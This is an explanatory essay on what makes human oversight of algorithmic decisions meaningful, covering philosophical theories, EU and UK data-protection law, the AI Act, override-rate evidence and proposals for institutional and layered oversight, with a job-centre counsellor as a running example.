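The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 promoted it from 2013. The group argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer tells her to, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for such weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years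 to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea that a person controls what she does if it comes from a decision process that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people and machines.

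The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

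Tracking does not require anyone to check individual outputs. If a job centre's software lowered a jobseeker's risk rating as soon as an employer registered his contract, it would respond to a relevant fact without human review. A reviewer can make tracking worse. The employment service wants its ratings to depend on whether a person will find work. A counsellor might lower every graduate's rating because she believes degrees protect people from unemployment. If she is wrong about the graduates whom the model rates high-risk, their final ratings will depend on her belief instead.

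The theory is less helpful when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. Virginia's judges, for example, were lenient to young offenders with high risk scores. Their sentences tracked youth, a traditional reason for mercy, but not the policy of basing leniency on risk.

Tracing fails sooner than tracking in the graduate's case. The counsellor sees only a few of the model's features, so she can hardly understand what it does. The developers understand the model but may not know how counsellors use it, and the manager who adopted it may understand neither. Adding a reviewer doesn't fill this gap in understanding unless the reviewer has the understanding the others lack. The gap exists before anyone disagrees about a case, whereas tracking fails only if the final ratings respond to the wrong things.

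### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the individual reviewer's main purpose to be reducing risk, and hold that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, builds on the same four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and describes systems in which reviewers did not meet them.

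| Condition | What the reviewer needs | The counsellor and the graduate | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that can prevent the harm | She can change the rating | Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | She can't tell whether the rating is wrong | Physicians who did not notice that a heart-sound system was failing |
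| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | She probably has it | A monitor whose job is so dull that her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | She probably has them | Australian welfare staff whose targets rewarded them for issuing debt notices quickly |

Epistemic access is the first condition the counsellor fails to meet. Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer needs only enough knowledge to achieve her objectives. The counsellor's objective is to keep correct ratings and change wrong ones, so she has enough knowledge only if she can tell them apart. The definition identifies the right problem, but an organisation can't use it to certify a reviewer without testing whether she can make that distinction. Asking her whether she understands the case isn't enough, because a reviewer with a false belief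 about graduates will mistake it for knowledge.

The other conditions can fail once she disagrees with the output. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone if she thinks she can't justify changing it. Requiring counsellors to state which fact the algorithm lacked has this drawback. The service could also require a reason for keeping a contested rating, so that keeping it is no easier than changing it, although this would take more of her time.

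Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. So a counsellor who could not have known that a rating was wrong is not morally responsible for leaving it in place, even though she had the power to change it, but her employer may still consider her responsible.

### When a decision counts as automated

European data protection law starts with the narrower question of whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits them, or the person explicitly consents. Under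 the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply if a human takes part before the decision is made, whereas human intervention afterwards is a remedy for the person affected. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) describes the same two roles in British law.

The first role gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer for appearance's sake. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes guidelines from the European authorities meant to prevent this. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant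 data.

The counsellor has the authority to change a rating, knows her job and reads the file. She could satisfy every part of that test and still make the ratings less accurate, because the test covers whether her judgement played a real part in the decision, not whether it was good.

The EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scores in December 2023. The German company SCHUFA sold banks a score that predicted whether a customer would repay, and a bank employee formally decided on each loan. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), Barot, an analyst at the French data protection regulator, explains that the employees' involvement was not meaningful because they systematically relied on the score. The court's own test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. If it does, calculating the score is already an automated decision, and the company that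 calculates it must comply with Article 22.

The Court did not say what share of scores a lender must follow to count as drawing strongly on them. A high share can also overstate the lender's reliance, because the lender may have reached some of the same decisions independently. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, but it should concern any agency whose staff nearly always accept an algorithm's output.

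### Britain's later safeguard

Britain has made it easier to make automated decisions first and involve a person afterwards. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

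Article 22A, set out in *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. As safeguards for significant decisions of this kind, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

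If a model refuses a jobseeker a training place and he asks for a human review, the reviewer may be better placed than the counsellor was, because the jobseeker can tell her what the model missed. He might say, for example, that an employer has withdrawn a job offer, and she can check this. But Article 22C helps only people who realise that something is wrong and take the trouble to complain. Even in professional tennis, players' challenges left most of the officials' mistakes on close calls uncorrected.

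Employers do not always know which rules apply to them. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about applicants. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many of them had described their tools as decision support. An employer who mistakes solely automated decisions for decision support will not provide the Article 22C safeguards, so applicants get no real human review before the decision and have no remedy after it.

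The ICO consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance meant to clarify the boundary. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### What the AI Act requires for reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

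Article 14(4) lists what the person overseeing a system must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) stop the system safely

Sterz and colleagues match points (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. The Act has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do rather than what they want. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

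Point (b) covers only automation bias and omits other ways reviewers go wrong, such as algorithm aversion and selective adherence. In the clinical studies where physicians overrode a more accurate AI too often, training that warned them only about automation bias could have made the problem worse. Sterz and colleagues also find point (b) out of place, because it singles out one psychological bias among many.

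Point (d) lets the counsellor override the graduate's rating but sets no standard for when she should. She would have to get that standard from points (a) and (c), and it is unclear how much understanding they require. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list never mentions the system's inputs. Access to inputs mattered at the Allegheny County child welfare hotline, where screeners could open the records behind a faulty score.

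European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details. But following their standards will create only a presumption that a provider has complied, so courts may still have to decide what effective oversight means. Until they do, a provider can give every overseer an override button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether that is enough.

### How regulators tell real review from token review

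The Dutch regulator, the EDPS and the CNIL's analyst largely agree that reviewers need time, training, usable screens and freedom from punishment. They disagree more about what makes a review meaningful.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome and have room to weigh factors that the algorithm leaves out. Barot similarly writes that oversight must offer a genuine alternative to the system's output. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, but says it is not interpreting the law.

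The bail judges' review was probably meaningful by the Dutch standard, because they had full authority and information that the algorithm lacked. It was not meaningful by the EDPS's definition, because most of them did worse than the algorithm. The EDPS's definition is closer to what the people affected by a decision need, but the Dutch one is easier to apply, because an organisation can check a reviewer's authority and workload today but may wait years to learn whether her decisions were better.

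The Dutch examples make the reviewer's task look easier than it often is. An algorithm flags a payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, or marks a warehouse worker as a poor performer because he came in late after a dentist's appointment. Anyone who learns about the comma or the appointment can see that the output is wrong. In another example, which is closer to epistemic conflict, an algorithm gives a job applicant 9 for leadership based on her writing style, and an assessor who has interviewed her disagrees. The regulator worries that the assessor will doubt herself because an impression is harder to defend than a number. But the example doesn't provide enough information to tell whether her impression is more accurate than the score, and it may be less so.

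Barot describes five ways of combining a person with a system:

1. The system makes a suggestion before the person decides.
2. The system raises an alert, and the person decides whether it is justified.
3. The person forms a view, and the system then offers an alternative.
4. Another algorithm decides whether the person or the system handles the case.
5. The person and the system decide independently, and a third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from which.

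She prefers the third and fifth because the person forms her own judgement. The EDPS also suggests recording a first judgement before revealing the output. Barot adds that these arrangements help much only when the person's opinion is not already fixed, because someone with a fixed opinion may simply reject the system's answer. That is a serious limitation for the counsellor, who has an opinion about graduates before she opens the file. The fifth arrangement works best in her case because someone else makes the final choice, but it costs more and won't help if that person holds the same belief.

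The fourth arrangement would spare people from checking every case, but Barot thinks it meets the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act only if people also intervene at several levels. An agency that sends only selected cases to a reviewer therefore has a legal problem as well as a statistical one.

The three also disagree on explanations. The Dutch regulator suggests that the screen could show which factors produced a score. The EDPS warns that an explanation of how a system normally works may not reveal that it is unreliable in an unusual case. Barot recommends telling reviewers about the system's known weaknesses and letting them practise on examples, including some where it was wrong despite high confidence. Her advice fits the employment experiment better, because the counsellors needed to know how often high ratings of graduates had been right, which a list of six factors could not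 show.

Another Dutch proposal aims to keep reviewers from treating the mere arrival of a file as a sign of guilt. When an algorithm selects people for investigation, the agency can add others chosen at random. Officials in the childcare benefits scandal had no such safeguard. The drawback is that some people the algorithm did not select will be investigated.

The Dutch regulator and the EDPS use the Polish employment service to show how an organisation can take away a power it has formally granted. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm there sorted jobseekers into three categories, and advisers could change the result. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm, but under these conditions that is weak evidence that they agreed with it.

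### Whether override rates can serve as proof

The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they reject the algorithm's output (the override rate). The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, calls this a starting point for further investigation. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final Dutch guidance of July 2025 includes override rates among its measures.

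An override rate is very little help in judging the quality of the review. This example uses the counsellor who is right 75% of the time and the algorithm that is right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors. The three counsellors below all override about 11% of ratings.

| Counsellor | Overrides when she is right | Overrides when the algorithm is right | Accuracy of final ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
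| Usually recognises a wrong output | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| Cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones | 34% | 34% | 82% |
| Is surest where she is mistaken | 10% | 47% | 76% |

The middle columns show percentages of the cases in which the counsellor and the algorithm disagree. The algorithm alone would be right 85% of the time, so only the first counsellor improves on it. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not distinguish her from the other two.

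Low rates of disagreement are just as ambiguous. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor rightly says that this raises questions about whether officers judged the cases independently, but a perfect reviewer would also agree with the system in 95% of cases if it were right that often.

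An override rate of zero is more informative. If a system is known to err and nobody has overridden it in thousands of cases, reviewers have corrected none of its mistakes. A substantial rate is fair evidence that people influence the decisions, which is what matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't show that they reduce risk, which is the purpose of oversight under the AI Act.

Treating any particular override rate as proof of meaningful control would also let an agency qualify by telling its staff to reject more outputs. The extra overrides would do harm unless the staff could tell which outputs were wrong.

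Planted errors, like the canaries proposed for AI agents, are better evidence. The Dutch regulator suggests using them and calls the practice "mystery shopping". But obvious errors would not test epistemic conflict. To test that, the employment service could give counsellors old files on graduates whom the model had rated high-risk, including some who found work and some who did not. Since the service already knows the outcomes, it could measure how often counsellors correct a wrong rating and how often they change a correct one.

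The regulator warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning an algorithm, as it did in Poland. Counsellors would have less to fear if the service used the results to improve the screen and the training rather than to rank individuals.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green argues that most of the research suggests people can't do so reliably.

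He also concludes that such policies let governments use controversial algorithms without fixing them. A government that wants to use such an algorithm faces objections that it is inaccurate, biased or unsuited to the decision, and a rule requiring human oversight appears to answer them. If the reviewer can't catch the algorithm's errors, the rule overcomes the objections without making the people affected any safer.

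Dutch policy shows how much can depend on the reviewer. In advice on automated decision-making, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use algorithms to select people for checks without a specific law, so that officials can assess each case with meaningful human intervention. It also required these bodies to examine the risk of discrimination in advance and at regular intervals. Green is concerned about cases where both the human assessment and the other safeguards are weak.

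Some respondents to the regulator's later consultation raised the same concern. They warned that reviewers can give a system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone to account, according to the regulator's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). They also warned of "policy washing", in which politicians build a decision into technology and nobody later takes responsibility for it.

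### Blame

Green argues that oversight rules let agencies and vendors shift blame for an algorithm's mistakes onto front-line staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs blame to protect the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators criticised her, but also found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a job in which long periods without incident made inattention likely.

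A reviewer who disagrees with an algorithm is especially exposed to blame. If the counsellor lowers the graduate's rating and he stays out of work, the file shows that she overruled a correct prediction. If she leaves a wrong rating alone, the mistake is only partly hers. Barot notes that when people attribute a decision to the algorithm, departing from it becomes riskier for the reviewer. She adds that more discretion brings more personal responsibility, so giving the counsellor more freedom could make her more reluctant to use it.

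The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends that organisations check the quality of reviewers' work but not punish them for mistakes. According to Sterz and colleagues' account, this is just as well as good management, because a reviewer who lacked epistemic access was not responsible. A manager who knew that counsellors could not recognise wrong ratings, and who could have changed the screen or withdrawn the model, does meet the conditions for responsibility that the counsellors fail to meet.

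### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. It has two stages:

1. The agency justifies in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It must show evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any planned human oversight works.
2. The agency publishes this justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

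Green would not allow an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. He also does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone, so an agency that cannot show its oversight works would have to make the decision without the algorithm.

For the employment service, the first stage would resemble the trial in six job centres, but run before the system went into general use. It should compare counsellors using the model against both counsellors working alone and the model alone. It should also report the results for graduates separately, because an average over all jobseekers could hide the conflict.

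Sterz and colleagues think that critics such as Green risk rejecting useful oversight along with the kind that fails. They point to cases in which people did catch a system's errors, including at the Allegheny County hotline, and to research on what helps people do so. Green can accept those cases, since his proposal allows oversight wherever evidence supports it. The two sides disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to put that burden on a public agency that can cut off someone's income.

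A stronger objection is that evidence gathered before deployment may not stay accurate. Reviewers can become complacent as they get used to a reliable system, and the model's accuracy can change with the job market. A test with correct inputs would also have missed the Allegheny fault. An agency would therefore need to repeat its tests after deployment, and approval should lapse if the results get worse.

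Besides accuracy, dignity is a reason to involve a person. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens connects human judgement with dignity, and someone who loses a benefit may want to explain himself to a person even if the decision stays the same. This is a good argument for giving him a hearing, but a poor one for adding a reviewer who never meets him and has a few seconds for his file.

### Spreading oversight across an organisation

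Two frameworks from 2026 address these problems by reducing the demands on the individual reviewer. Baum and Laux separate the people who help produce a decision from those who can correct it. Gaube and colleagues divide the work of correction into at least three layers. Real-time overseers change or stop single outputs. Systemic overseers look at many cases together and can retrain the model or redesign the task. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts, for instance by ordering a hospital to retrain a model after complaints from patients.

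This suits epistemic conflict well. The counsellor cannot find out from one file whether the model is wrong about graduates, but an analyst with several thousand closed files can. The analyst can then have the model corrected if it is wrong, or show counsellors the results if it is right. The counsellor could then concentrate on facts about the individual jobseeker that the analyst will never see, such as a signed contract.

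The systemic layer needs a record of disagreements, because the data don't show when a counsellor doubts a rating but leaves it in place. Respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested letting reviewers register that they disagree with an algorithm. If many counsellors registered doubts about the same kind of case, an analyst would know to examine those cases, and none of the counsellors would have had to risk an override.

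Collective oversight also has weaknesses. The EDPS warns that people who review samples of past decisions usually find errors after the harm has happened, and that anyone outside the sample gets no protection. Several layers of oversight can also miss the same problem, as officials and judges did in the Dutch benefits scandal. Johann Laux has proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken, with rotating roles, group decisions and a right to go to court. Rotation would limit the damage from one counsellor's odd belief, but wouldn't help if the whole office shared it.

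Spreading the work can also leave nobody in charge. Respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted large organisations to name a senior person who answers for the whole process. This would help satisfy the tracing condition if that person understands the system and can change it. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm.
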